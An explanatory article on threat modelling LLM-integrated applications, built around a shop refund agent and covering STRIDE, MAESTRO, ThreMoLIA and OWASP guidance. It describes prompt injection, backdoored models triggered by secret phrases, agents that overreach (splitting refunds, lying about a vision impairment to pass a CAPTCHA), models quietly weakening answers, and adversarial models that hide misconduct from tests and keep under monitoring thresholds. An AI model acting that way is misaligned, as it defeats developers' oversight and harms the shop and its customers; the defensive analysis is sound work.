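# How application developers build threat models of the language models they integrate

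## What does it mean to have a threat model of a language model?

A threat model is a written account of what a system does, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what the developers will do about it. Engineers write threat models for banking websites, phone apps and operating systems. In recent years many have also had to write them for software that contains a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

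Most of these developers rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and reach it through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) calls the resulting software, which sends text to the model and uses the reply, an LLM-integrated application. Its developer has to decide how much to rely on a component that somebody else built and that nobody can read line by line.

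### One request, from complaint to refund

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers and can pay refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. Before sending that message to the model, the shop's code adds the developer's instructions, which might tell the model to be polite, follow the refund policy and never refund more than the customer spent. The code then looks up and adds material that seems relevant, such as the order record, the policy itself and the customer's earlier emails. All the text that the model reads at once makes up its context window.

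The reply may be ordinary prose for the customer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in the details, such as which order to refund and how much. A tool is any function that the application lets the model call. The model cannot move money by itself. The shop's code reads the tool call, decides whether to carry it out and, if so, passes the request to the payment system, which credits the customer's card. The code then adds the result to the context window, and the model produces its next message or another tool call. Developers call a model an agent when it chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

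Other people's text enters the model's input before the model runs, and nothing happens in the outside world until the developer's code accepts a tool call.

### How a model differs from a software library

A hosted language model may give different answers to the same input, treat a customer's address as a command, or change without the developer installing a new version. A developer wouldn't expect any of this from an ordinary library, such as one that calculates sales tax.

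Identical requests to a model can produce different replies even at temperature zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the replies should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, sent a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so how it rounds them. With rewritten routines all 1,000 replies were the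 same, though the routines ran more slowly.

The variation can therefore be removed in principle, but developers who rent a model generally have to accept it. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that even at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". Such differences are harmless when replies use two names for the same birthplace, but may do harm when replies disagree about the amount of a refund. Passing a test once is evidence of how often the assistant behaves well, but the developer cannot assume that it will pass again. Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out that existing threat modelling methods were developed around deterministic software, where that assumption was safe.

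The mixing of instructions and data is harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the model with a database. A developer can mark a customer's entry as data, and the database engine will then never run it as a command. A model has no such division. It receives the developer's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can label the untrusted parts, and providers can train models to give priority to instructions, but both measures only make it less likely that the model will confuse data with instructions.

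The provider can also change the model after the developer has tested it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software dependencies, which developers version, test and deliberately adopt. A hosted model may start refusing requests it used to answer, or return output the application can no longer parse, while its address stays the same. The provider may also retire the model. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual life of a model version at twelve to eighteen months from general release.

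*LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends requesting a dated model version instead of a general name, but this only partly helps. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 replies from six OpenAI model names over two months, with the prompt and settings fixed. Each reply included a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration that produced it. The dated name with the fewest codes still returned 37 different ones, and the general name gpt-4.1 returned 223. The codes track changes in OpenAI's set-up, but OpenAI does not publish exactly what they cover, so a new code does not prove that the answers changed.

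Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They queried 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the first token of a reply. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at its competitor Chutes.

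Some changes are large enough for users to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, the model kept the same name throughout. A provider may also treat requests differently depending on their subject. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would quietly give weaker replies to some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic apologised and, according to WinBuzzer (2026), arranged to send such requests visibly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tells developers that its safety checks sometimes block harmless technical work, and advises them to set up their own fallback model.

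### Four questions and four terms

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written jointly by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", which the shop answers by describing the path from complaint to refund. The second is "What can go wrong?", and the third is what the team will do about each problem. The fourth, "Did we do a good enough job?", is a check on the team's own work. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, says these questions organise most modern work in the field.

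The second question is the hard one for language models. Security engineers usually answer it by imagining an attacker, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls this the most important and difficult part of the job. But a model can pay the wrong refund when nobody is attacking. The guidance also tells teams to state their assumptions, such as "We assume that all authenticated users have benign intent," and ask what follows if they are false. The shop might similarly assume that the model follows the developer's instructions. Much of the work of threat modeling a language model is deciding which of these assumptions to keep.

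Four older or newer terms from computer security recur in that discussion.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, so something has to check them. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives connections to third-party services as an example, and a rented model is such a service. In the shop, one boundary is where the model's tool call reaches the refund code.

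Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, mainly to limit the damage from "an accident or error". Under this principle, the shop's assistant could open only the order of the customer it is serving.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's intent. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate doesn't interact with the system and only writes a document that it later processes.

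A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority tricked it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the system, and no way to keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was to make a program state which authority it is using for each action. David C doubts that any remedy so complete will work for language models, and calls them "inherently confusable".

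### Five ways a model can fail its developer

The shop might find a £400 refund on a £40 kettle, with a log entry showing that the model made the tool call. The developer can't tell from that entry what kind of problem the shop has, because at least five kinds of model could have produced it.

| Kind of model | Who or what causes the failure | Do failures come separately or together? | Might the model conceal them? |
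|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible | Nobody: the model makes a mistake | Mostly separately | No, although a mistake can look convincing |
| Steerable | An outsider who writes text that the model reads | Wherever that text reaches | If the text tells it to |
| Tampered | Someone who altered the model, or a component supplied with it, before the developer received it | Possibly together, on a signal | If the alteration provides for it |
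| Overreaching | The model, which pursues its assigned task by means the developer did not allow | Whenever a similar task meets a similar obstacle | Sometimes, where openness would hinder the task |
| Adversarial | The model, which works against the developer's aims of its own accord | Possibly together, at a moment that suits it | Yes |

A fallible model may misplace a decimal point or invent a refund rule. Most such errors affect only the request in which they occur, but they can spread if the application saves the model's output and feeds it back to the model later. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, calls this pattern cascading hallucination.

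If the model is steerable, the explanation may be a hidden line in the customer's email. Other customers' requests go through normally. The attacker can try again as often as the shop allows. Because replies vary, wording that fails nine times may work on the tenth. If the attacker plants the line in a help page, it affects every request that retrieves the page.

A tampered model may work properly for months and overpay only when a message contains a particular phrase. Chauvin and colleagues write that insiders, bad updates and a compromised supply chain can introduce such changes. The developer's tests will probably miss the fault unless they happen to include the phrase.

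Overreaching is different because the model is still doing the job it was given. Suppose the developer told the assistant to leave no complaint unresolved and capped each refund at £50. The customer demanded £400, and the model made eight payments of £50. Nobody attacked the system, and the model did not misread anything. OWASP cites an agent that, to complete its task, got past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out, by hiring a person and falsely claiming to have a vision impairment.

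An adversarial model would have made the payment to pursue a goal the developer never set, and might have logged a plausible reason for it. A developer can include this possibility in a threat model without claiming that current models are adversarial. Whether a model is adversarial or overreaching depends on whose goal the action serves, which an outside observer may be unable to tell. Published categories do not always separate the two. OWASP has a single heading for misaligned and deceptive behaviour, and its examples include both a trading agent that breaks rules to make a profit and an agent that acts to prevent its own shutdown.

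Failures can do more damage when they happen together than when they are spread out. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and the model gets one in 1,000 wrong, staff have ten bad refunds to correct each day. A model that made no errors for 999 days and then failed on every request on the thousandth would have the same average error rate, but could ruin the shop. Checks are also less reliable when failures happen together. Suppose a second model reviews each refund and misses one in 100 of the bad ones. If the two models err independently, both get one request in 100,000 wrong. But if both run on the same tampered model, the reviewer may let every bad refund through.

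A developer can learn less from testing a model that conceals bad behavior. Ten thousand trial requests that resemble real traffic give a fair estimate of a fallible model's error rate. They are much weaker evidence about an adversarial model, which might behave well as long as there are signs that it is being tested.

### What "untrusted" leaves open

Developers often say that they do not trust the model, and they may mean any of the five. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early worked example by the security consultant GTKlondike, advises readers to "treat all LLM output as untrusted" because users and outside sources can influence what the model produces. GTKlondike leaves out invented facts, as a known limitation to plan around, and poisoned training data, for lack of convincing cases outside academic research. This account therefore treats the model mainly as steerable.

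That scope is reasonable for some applications, but it affects what developers decide to allow. Suppose the shop's refund team shares GTKlondike's view, so it screens incoming emails and blocks large refunds whenever a stranger's text is in the context window. The accounts team also calls the model untrusted, but its concern is that the model might overreach. The shop then adds a nightly job in which the model reconciles the company's own ledgers, with no outside text. The refund team sees no one who could steer the model, so it would give the model full access to the records. The accounts team would refuse, because a model told to make the totals match could alter an entry to do so.

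## How does a developer build such a threat model, step by step?

A developer usually starts by drawing a diagram of the application's parts and the data that passes between them, marking where that data must be checked, and listing what the model can read and do. The developer then uses the diagram to look for threats, ranks them, and chooses and tests safeguards. When the model or its tools change, the developer repeats the process.

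The support agent in this example works for a larger shop than the one described above. It reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The figures are illustrative. The agent handles 10,000 tickets a day and can refund up to $500 on each. One ticket in 1,000 contains planted instructions, and 5% of those tickets get the agent to issue a refund.

### Drawing the system

Most methods use a data flow diagram, which consists of outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows that connect them. In the refund agent's diagram, the customer and the payment company are outside parties. The order database and the refund policy are data stores, and the code that pays refunds is a process.

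The developer has to decide how much of the system to draw. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) modelled a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Their diagram has ten processes, three of which use a language model, along with seven data stores and 27 data flows. They analysed only the processes that involve the model and the flows in and out of them, which keeps the work manageable. But a developer who did the same for the refund agent might never ask who can edit the refund policy, because the editing happens one step before the policy reaches the model.

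It is also unclear what kind of element the model is. The security firm Bishop Fox points out that an AI agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. In some methods, developers look up likely threats by type of element, so the type they choose affects which threats they consider. If the developer draws the model as a process inside the shop's own systems, its tool calls look like internal traffic and may go unchecked. If the developer instead draws the rented model as an outside party, separate from the shop's code that calls it, there is a trust boundary between the two.

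A diagram won't show everything that matters. For example, adding "leave no complaint unresolved" to the refund agent's instructions may change what the agent does without changing the diagram. Mbaka and colleagues, whose work Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues review, found that written descriptions were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete.

### Marking the trust boundaries

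Customers' text crosses one boundary when it enters the model, and the model's refund requests cross another when they leave it. Developers often guard neither boundary, and Leath and Huang (2026) report in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that in the vast majority of the agent codebases they scanned, users' text passed through the model and into tools with almost no checks. They give no exact count, and they scanned the code with their own product, TITO.

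An agent's boundaries are hard to mark because its model determines at run time which parts communicate, whereas ordinary software fixes this in its code. A ticket about a late parcel normally leads to a look-up in the order database, but it could lead to a refund if the refund tool is available. The developer therefore needs a boundary at every tool the model could call, including those it rarely uses.

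### Listing what the model can read and do

*A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, presented at the software engineering conference FSE) offers an orderly way to make this list. It studies custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure for particular purposes, and sorts everything that enters or leaves them into five channels: conversation, files, network connections, commands that run code, and authentication (logins to other services). The refund agent reads tickets (conversation) and the receipts that customers attach (files), and it may open a courier's tracking page (network). It runs no code, but it uses the shop's login at the payment company (authentication).

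Developers tend to write down what a tool is for, but they also need to know what its login permits. If the refund tool's login allows transfers to any bank account, a bug in the tool could put far more than refunds at risk. The list should also include anything the agent writes and later reads. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants a false refund policy in memory that several agents share.

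Tao and colleagues then consider whether the user, the custom GPT, or both might misuse each channel. They call a GPT malicious if its developer set it up to do harm, as with a grammar checker that returns malware when someone uploads a Word document. In this scheme, the underlying model has no aims of its own and does what the developer or the user tells it.

The study used STRIDE, a checklist explained below, to identify 26 attack vectors and confirmed 19 of them, wholly or partly, on the real platform. It left out some tests that might have disrupted the platform. The study doesn't show how many threats the method misses or whether a different developer would arrive at the same list.

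### Finding threats with STRIDE

Developers usually start with Microsoft's STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. For each element in the diagram, the developer asks which of these threats could occur there. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each category a new meaning for AI systems, shown in the right-hand column.

| STRIDE category | Example for the refund agent | AI version |
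|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another customer and claims that customer's refund | Someone imitates a trusted model's interface to collect users' prompts |
| Tampering | An outsider edits the refund policy that the agent reads | Someone poisons the model or its training data |
| Repudiation | The shop cannot prove who ordered a refund | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
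| Information disclosure | The agent reveals another customer's address | Someone recovers private training data by querying the model repeatedly |
| Denial of service | A flood of tickets blocks the queue | Someone sends inputs that make the model use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | A planted instruction gives a customer the agent's power to issue refunds | A prompt gets round the model's safety training |

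A developer needs both columns. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz count planted instructions as a way around the model's safety training, but an instruction to refund $50 may not break any safety rule, because issuing refunds is the agent's normal work. The problem is that this customer had no right to order a refund.

STRIDE is simple to learn, but a study by Scandariato and colleagues, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found it fairly slow to apply and prone to missing threats. STRIDE's categories also describe what attackers do, so they have no obvious place for a refund that the agent gets wrong without an attacker's involvement.

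Some extensions add categories. *Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025) adds "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding". "Misunderstanding" covers bad judgements by a model that lacks context as well as those an attacker causes, so the mistaken refund fits there. Novack, who works for a security vendor, places seven of 25 threats from OWASP's lists in the new categories but reports no trial of the method.

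Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, add a single category for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. The mistaken refund still fits no category, because nobody attacked the system. ASTRIDE is also a program in which several image-reading models examine the diagram and another language model combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 computer-generated records to train and test the image-reading models. Their evidence is a set of training curves, which show signs of overfitting, and some worked examples. In one example, a model that had found a single threat in a diagram found three after training. They do not report what share of the threats in real systems the program finds.

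### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers instead of starting from kinds of attack. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, numbers them from the bottom:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

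The developer assigns each part of the application to a layer, goes through the typical threats for that layer, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The refund policy belongs to layer 2. A line planted in the policy could redirect the model in layer 1, which would then call the refund tool through the framework in layer 3. A developer who examined each part alone might miss that path.

Huang gives the model its own layer, but every threat listed there is something people do to the model, such as hiding a trigger in it, poisoning its training data or stealing a copy. Huang criticises older methods for neglecting agents whose goals depart from their intended purpose, though the example is a corrupted stock-trading agent that maximises losses. A developer who works from these lists would cover a model that someone has tampered with well, and could easily leave out a model that is itself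 adversarial.

Huang reports no test of MAESTRO. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, have since applied it to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, and Leath and Huang built its first three layers into TITO. In the one scan Leath and Huang describe in detail, TITO took about three seconds to find 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in an agent with five tools. They do not compare the nine threats with a list of known flaws in the agent, so readers cannot tell how many TITO missed. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) also lists threats absent from a guide that applies MAESTRO's layers, such as an agent mixing up messages from several other agents with different roles.

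### Letting a language model write the draft

Threat modeling takes time and expertise that many teams lack. Jedrzejewski and colleagues designed ThreMoLIA to have a language model write the first draft of the threat model. The developer supplies design documents and a data flow diagram. The program retrieves relevant entries from STRIDE, OWASP's lists and other catalogues, has the model list the threats, and checks the result.

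A language model therefore appears twice, as part of the application and as the analyst. If the shop used the same model for both, a tampered or adversarial model could leave itself off the list.

In the first trial, Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 a description of one simple application. For *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), Adamov, Fucci and colleagues ran a larger trial on two applications that other developers had deliberately built with security flaws, 70 in all. The team gave diagrams of the applications to ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. An expert then judged whether each flaw matched at least one of the threats each tool listed. ThreMoLIA's threats matched 65 flaws, and those from Microsoft's tool matched 39.

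One of the applications was a bank whose AI customer support had ten flaws. ThreMoLIA covered all ten, while Microsoft's tool covered none. Of the other 60 flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 55 and Microsoft's tool 39, so ThreMoLIA's advantage is not limited to AI flaws. Its total of 65 is somewhat generous because it combines two runs on the bank that had extra documentation. With the diagrams alone, it covered 53.

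The larger weakness is that Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, on the ground that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. A tool could therefore get a full score by listing every possible threat, and the developer would have to read them all. They also tested their own tool, and on only two applications. Both are public, so GPT-5 may have recognized them from its training data, although the team renamed them to reduce that risk.

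Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran one of the few tests by people who did not invent the methods. They searched the literature in June 2025, screened 337 papers and kept eight, half of which dealt with older kinds of machine learning. They applied three of the remaining methods to the email system described above and compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language model applications. The methods found different threats, and gave limited help with risks from the software supply chain, which is how a tampered model would arrive, and with security problems that centre on people. Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods after reading a report of the results, without having used the methods themselves.

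Unpredictable behaviour may be a wider gap. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale where Nguyen and colleagues expected at least 2. The ranking depends on their list of threats, which a generative model drafted and an expert then reviewed.

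### How the list changes with the kind of model

None of these methods requires the developer to go through all five kinds of model in turn. Suppose the shop has already limited each refund to $50. Going through the five kinds for the refund agent then adds different entries to the threat model for each kind.

| If the model is... | The developer adds | What the $50 limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
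| Fallible | The agent misreads an order and pays too much, too little or the wrong person | Customers who never get the refund they are owed |
| Steerable | A ticket, receipt or help page tells the agent to pay | One planted line in the refund policy, which thousands of tickets may draw on |
| Tampered | The agent pays whenever a ticket contains a secret phrase | Anyone who knows the phrase can send it many times |
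| Overreaching | The agent splits a large refund into small ones, or edits an order so that it qualifies | Several payments on the same order |
| Adversarial | The agent pays out on many tickets at once, or on a few each day, and logs plausible reasons | Losses spread over many small refunds |

The developer may also have to rule out safeguards that don't work against a particular threat. A log in which the agent explains each refund helps staff find honest mistakes, but it is poor evidence if the agent might be hiding something. Staff would then need records that the payment code writes independently. Similarly, a second copy of the same model that checks refunds before they go out may catch a slip by the first, but if someone tampered with the model, both copies have the same fault.

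Most of the methods above focus on the steerable and tampered models, where an attacker causes the harm. To cover the other cases, a developer can go back to each tool on the diagram and ask what would happen if the model called it wrongly with no attacker present.

### Ranking the threats

Teams cannot deal with everything on the list. For one moderately complex agent, TITO produced 204 recommendations. The developer has to choose what to rank by, and the usual choice is expected loss. For planted instructions, the refund agent's figures give:

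10,000 tickets × 0.1% × 5% × $500 = $250 a day

That is one successful attack every two days. A limit of $50 per refund cuts the expected loss to $25 a day, which the shop might accept.

The calculation assumes that attackers keep sending ten such tickets a day, but an attacker who finds wording that works has an incentive to send more. With 1,000 planted tickets a day and the same success rate, the shop would lose $2,500 a day despite the limit.

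A fault in the model itself, however, could affect every ticket. At the $50 limit, 10,000 wrongful refunds would cost $500,000 in a day. That is a tenth of the $5 million they would cost without the limit, but it could still close the shop. Only a cap on the agent's total daily refunds bounds the loss regardless of the cause or the number of tickets affected.

If such a fault happened just once in 20,000 days, or about 55 years, it would cost as much on average as the planted instructions, $25 a day. Nobody has the data to show that a rented model has this fault less often than that, so the developer has no evidence for dismissing it as too unlikely.

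Scoring systems can hide unlikely but severe threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Scores up to 5 are low, 6 to 11 medium, 12 to 19 high, and 20 or more critical. They give a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights. Poisoning therefore scores at most 5 and always ranks as low risk, even if it could ruin the shop. Direct prompt injection gets a likelihood of 5, so it reaches medium with an impact of only 2. The developer can avoid this problem by ranking the threats twice, once by expected loss and once by worst-case loss.

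Ratings also depend on who gives them, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge. Nor do they carry over from one application to another. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) drew on 198 works about attacks and defences and found that a threat's severity changes with the deployment. A planted instruction does much less harm if the agent only drafts replies for staff to send than if it sends them itself.

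### Choosing safeguards and testing them

For each threat near the top of either ranking, the developer can remove the power that makes it possible, limit that power, add a check, or accept the risk. Safeguards often fail because they limit the wrong quantity. The overreaching agent that split one refund into eight payments kept each payment within its limit, so the shop also needs a limit per order.

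Suppose legitimate refunds total about $9,000 a day. A daily cap of $15,000 leaves room for a busy day and reduces the most the shop could lose in a day from $500,000 to $15,000. The cap also creates a new threat, because an attacker who uses it up by noon stops honest customers from getting refunds until the next day. And the shop could still lose up to $105,000 if nobody notices the fault for a week, so someone has to investigate when refunds are unusually high.

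Human approval can fail in similar ways. Nguyen and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests begin to approve them without looking. They also describe systems that carry out a request if nobody answers in time. With a two-hour deadline, a request that arrives late on Friday goes through before anyone returns on Monday. If refunds need approval, the system should refuse any request that nobody answers by the deadline.

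Testing shows whether the safeguards work. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They tried each of 50 attack prompts three times, because the chatbot's replies vary. About 80% of the attempts succeeded. They then stripped markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put labels around emails to mark them as customers' text. The success rate fell to 15%.

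The improvement is large, but it comes from one small model in a test environment. If 15% of planted instructions worked on the refund agent, the expected loss with the $50 limit would be $75 a day instead of $25. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its instructions or produced forbidden content. A test of the refund agent should count only what matters to the shop, such as whether money moved.

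Even if none of 50 different attack prompts worked, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the same 50 prompts does little to narrow that range.

The daily cap is much easier to test because the test doesn't need the model. A short script can send the payment code 10,000 refund requests of $50 each and check that refunds stop at $15,000. If they do, the cap holds whether the model sending the requests is mistaken, deceived or hostile, which testing only the model's answers can't establish.

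### Repeating the work

A threat model goes out of date when a developer adds a tool, rewrites the agent's instructions or connects a new source of data. Leath and Huang call this drift and regard it as the main problem. They recommend running TITO on every proposed code change. TITO compares the threats before and after the change and shows the developer only the new ones, because developers would soon stop reading a full list. The team can set it to block any change that adds a critical threat.

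The shop needs to repeat its tests on a schedule and whenever it moves to a new model version, because scanning code will not reveal that a provider has altered a rented model. It also has to decide what test result would make it switch the agent off, which is easier to do before refunds go wrong.

New tools need the most care, because they can bypass safeguards that still work as designed. Suppose the shop lets the agent send replacement goods as well as refunds. The payment code still enforces the $15,000 cap on refunds, but replacements do not count towards it. A faulty agent could send out a $500 coffee machine on every ticket until the warehouse ran out. The developer has to add the warehouse to the diagram and give replacements their own daily cap.

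## What does published guidance tell developers to assume about the model?

Published guidance mostly tells developers to assume that the model will make mistakes and that outsiders will sometimes fool it. More recently, OWASP and several governments' cyber agencies have also warned that an agent may break its developer's rules, or deceive people, even when nobody has attacked it. They give less advice on handling that case, and some of the safeguards they recommend would work only against an outsider.

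### Excessive agency, whatever the cause

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023 and revised it for 2025 and 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* compares it to OWASP's older list of web application risks. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition. The first two editions dealt mainly with people who attack the model, extract data through it or tamper with what it learns from. Each also had one entry about people believing the model's mistakes.

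OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* concerns the damage an application can do when its model produces bad output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". In some common triggers OWASP lists, the model invents something because the prompt was poor or the model is weak, or it follows instructions planted by a malicious user, a compromised extension or another agent. These triggers describe models that can make mistakes or be manipulated. OWASP doesn't list a model with aims of its own as a trigger, but its definition is broad enough to include one.

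OWASP traces the problem to three things a developer controls: the functions an agent can call, the permissions behind them, and how much the agent does without approval. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The extension that reads the mailbox can also send messages, so a malicious email can get the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this without having to detect the malicious email, by using an extension that only reads mail, using a login that only permits reading, or making the user press "send" on every message.

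OWASP also tells developers not to let the model decide whether an action is allowed. The system that receives the request should check it every time. For the refund agent, the payment code would look up what the customer paid and refuse to refund more, whatever reason the agent gave. OWASP recommends logging and rate limits as well, but says these only reduce the damage.

The entry is less useful once a developer has removed everything the agent doesn't need. The refund agent needs to issue refunds, so even with no excess functions or permissions, it could keep sending money to the wrong people, up to any limits the shop has set.

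### Designing for a model that will be fooled

OWASP released the current edition in August 2026. An SC Media article produced with OWASP lists the ten entries. The examples below apply them to the refund agent.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What could happen to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A customer hides an instruction in a photo of a receipt |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The agent puts one customer's address in a reply to another |
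| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The refund tool also lets the agent change customers' bank details |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An add-on for reading receipts contains malicious code |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the model's training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Someone sends enormous tickets, and the shop's bill for the model soars |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The agent invents a refund rule and pays out under it |
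| 8 | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the agent to reveal its fraud rules |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An outsider plants a document that the shop's search system retrieves for many tickets |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The shop's website runs code that the agent put in a reply |

The ninth entry refers to embeddings, the lists of numbers that many applications use to find documents with similar meanings. About three quarters of the ranking came from practitioners' votes, and the rest came from incident records.

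The advice that accompanies the OWASP list matters more to a threat model than the ranking does. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the security company Mend.io, the project's leaders tell developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the same advice in more detail, saying that developers should assume someone will eventually get past the boundary between instructions and data, and should restrict both what the model may do and where its output can go.

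Suppose one shop buys a filter that reduces the success rate of planted instructions from 5% to 0.5%. If it receives ten tickets a day containing such instructions and limits each refund to $50, its expected loss falls from $25 a day to $2.50. A second shop buys no filter but caps total refunds at $15,000 a day. The filter does more to reduce losses at ten tickets a day, but if an attacker finds wording that always gets past it and sends 1,000 tickets in a day, the first shop loses $50,000 and the second loses at most $15,000. A shop can have both, but OWASP's point is that only the cap still works after the model has failed.

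In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". This covers models that make mistakes and models that someone manipulates, since "fooled" implies that somebody does the fooling. It may not prompt a developer to ask what the model would do when no outsider is involved and it has misunderstood nothing.

The nightly job that reconciles the shop's ledgers, for example, reads no text from outside the company, so a developer who expects the model to be fooled would find no obvious way in for an attacker. The misinformation entry would lead the developer to check the arithmetic. Neither assumption gives the developer a reason to check whether the model deliberately altered a ledger entry to make the totals match. A developer who followed the containment advice for every job would still prevent this, because the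 job would have no permission to change past entries.

### What the model reads is not secret

Hidden context is text that the application gives the model but does not mean users to see, such as the developer's instructions, tool descriptions and company policy. Developers sometimes treat it as private. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover it, to keep passwords and other credentials out of it, and never to rely on it as the only control over what the agent may do.

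The shop might have told its agent to approve any refund under $50 without a photo. A customer who gets the agent to reveal this rule knows to claim $49. Rewording the instruction won't help, so the shop has to assume that dishonest customers know the threshold, and either accept the losses or have the payment code count each customer's claims without a photo. SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, similarly says that the wording of a leaked prompt usually matters less than the weakness it reveals, such as a password in the text or a rule that only the model enforces.

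OWASP is concerned here with outsiders who extract the developer's instructions. But the model also reads everything in its context window, which matters if the model itself might be adversarial. If the instructions mention that staff review every refund above $40, such a model could keep its wrongful refunds at $39. A developer who wants to cover that case should keep monitoring details out of the model's context as well as hidden from customers.

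### When the model becomes an actor

The 2026 edition of OWASP's GenAI LLM Top 10 distinguishes between models that are components and models that are actors. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* explains that a model becomes an actor when the developer gives it tools, lasting memory and the ability to take actions. The developer should then also use OWASP's separate list for agents. Mend.io suggests sorting an organisation's AI systems by whether each can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to.

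An assistant that drafts replies for the shop's staff to edit is a component. If the shop lets the same model send the replies and pay refunds, the model becomes more like an actor. The distinction depends on what the model is allowed to do, and calling it an actor doesn't imply that it has aims of its own. The component list also includes excessive agency, even though that is largely about actions.

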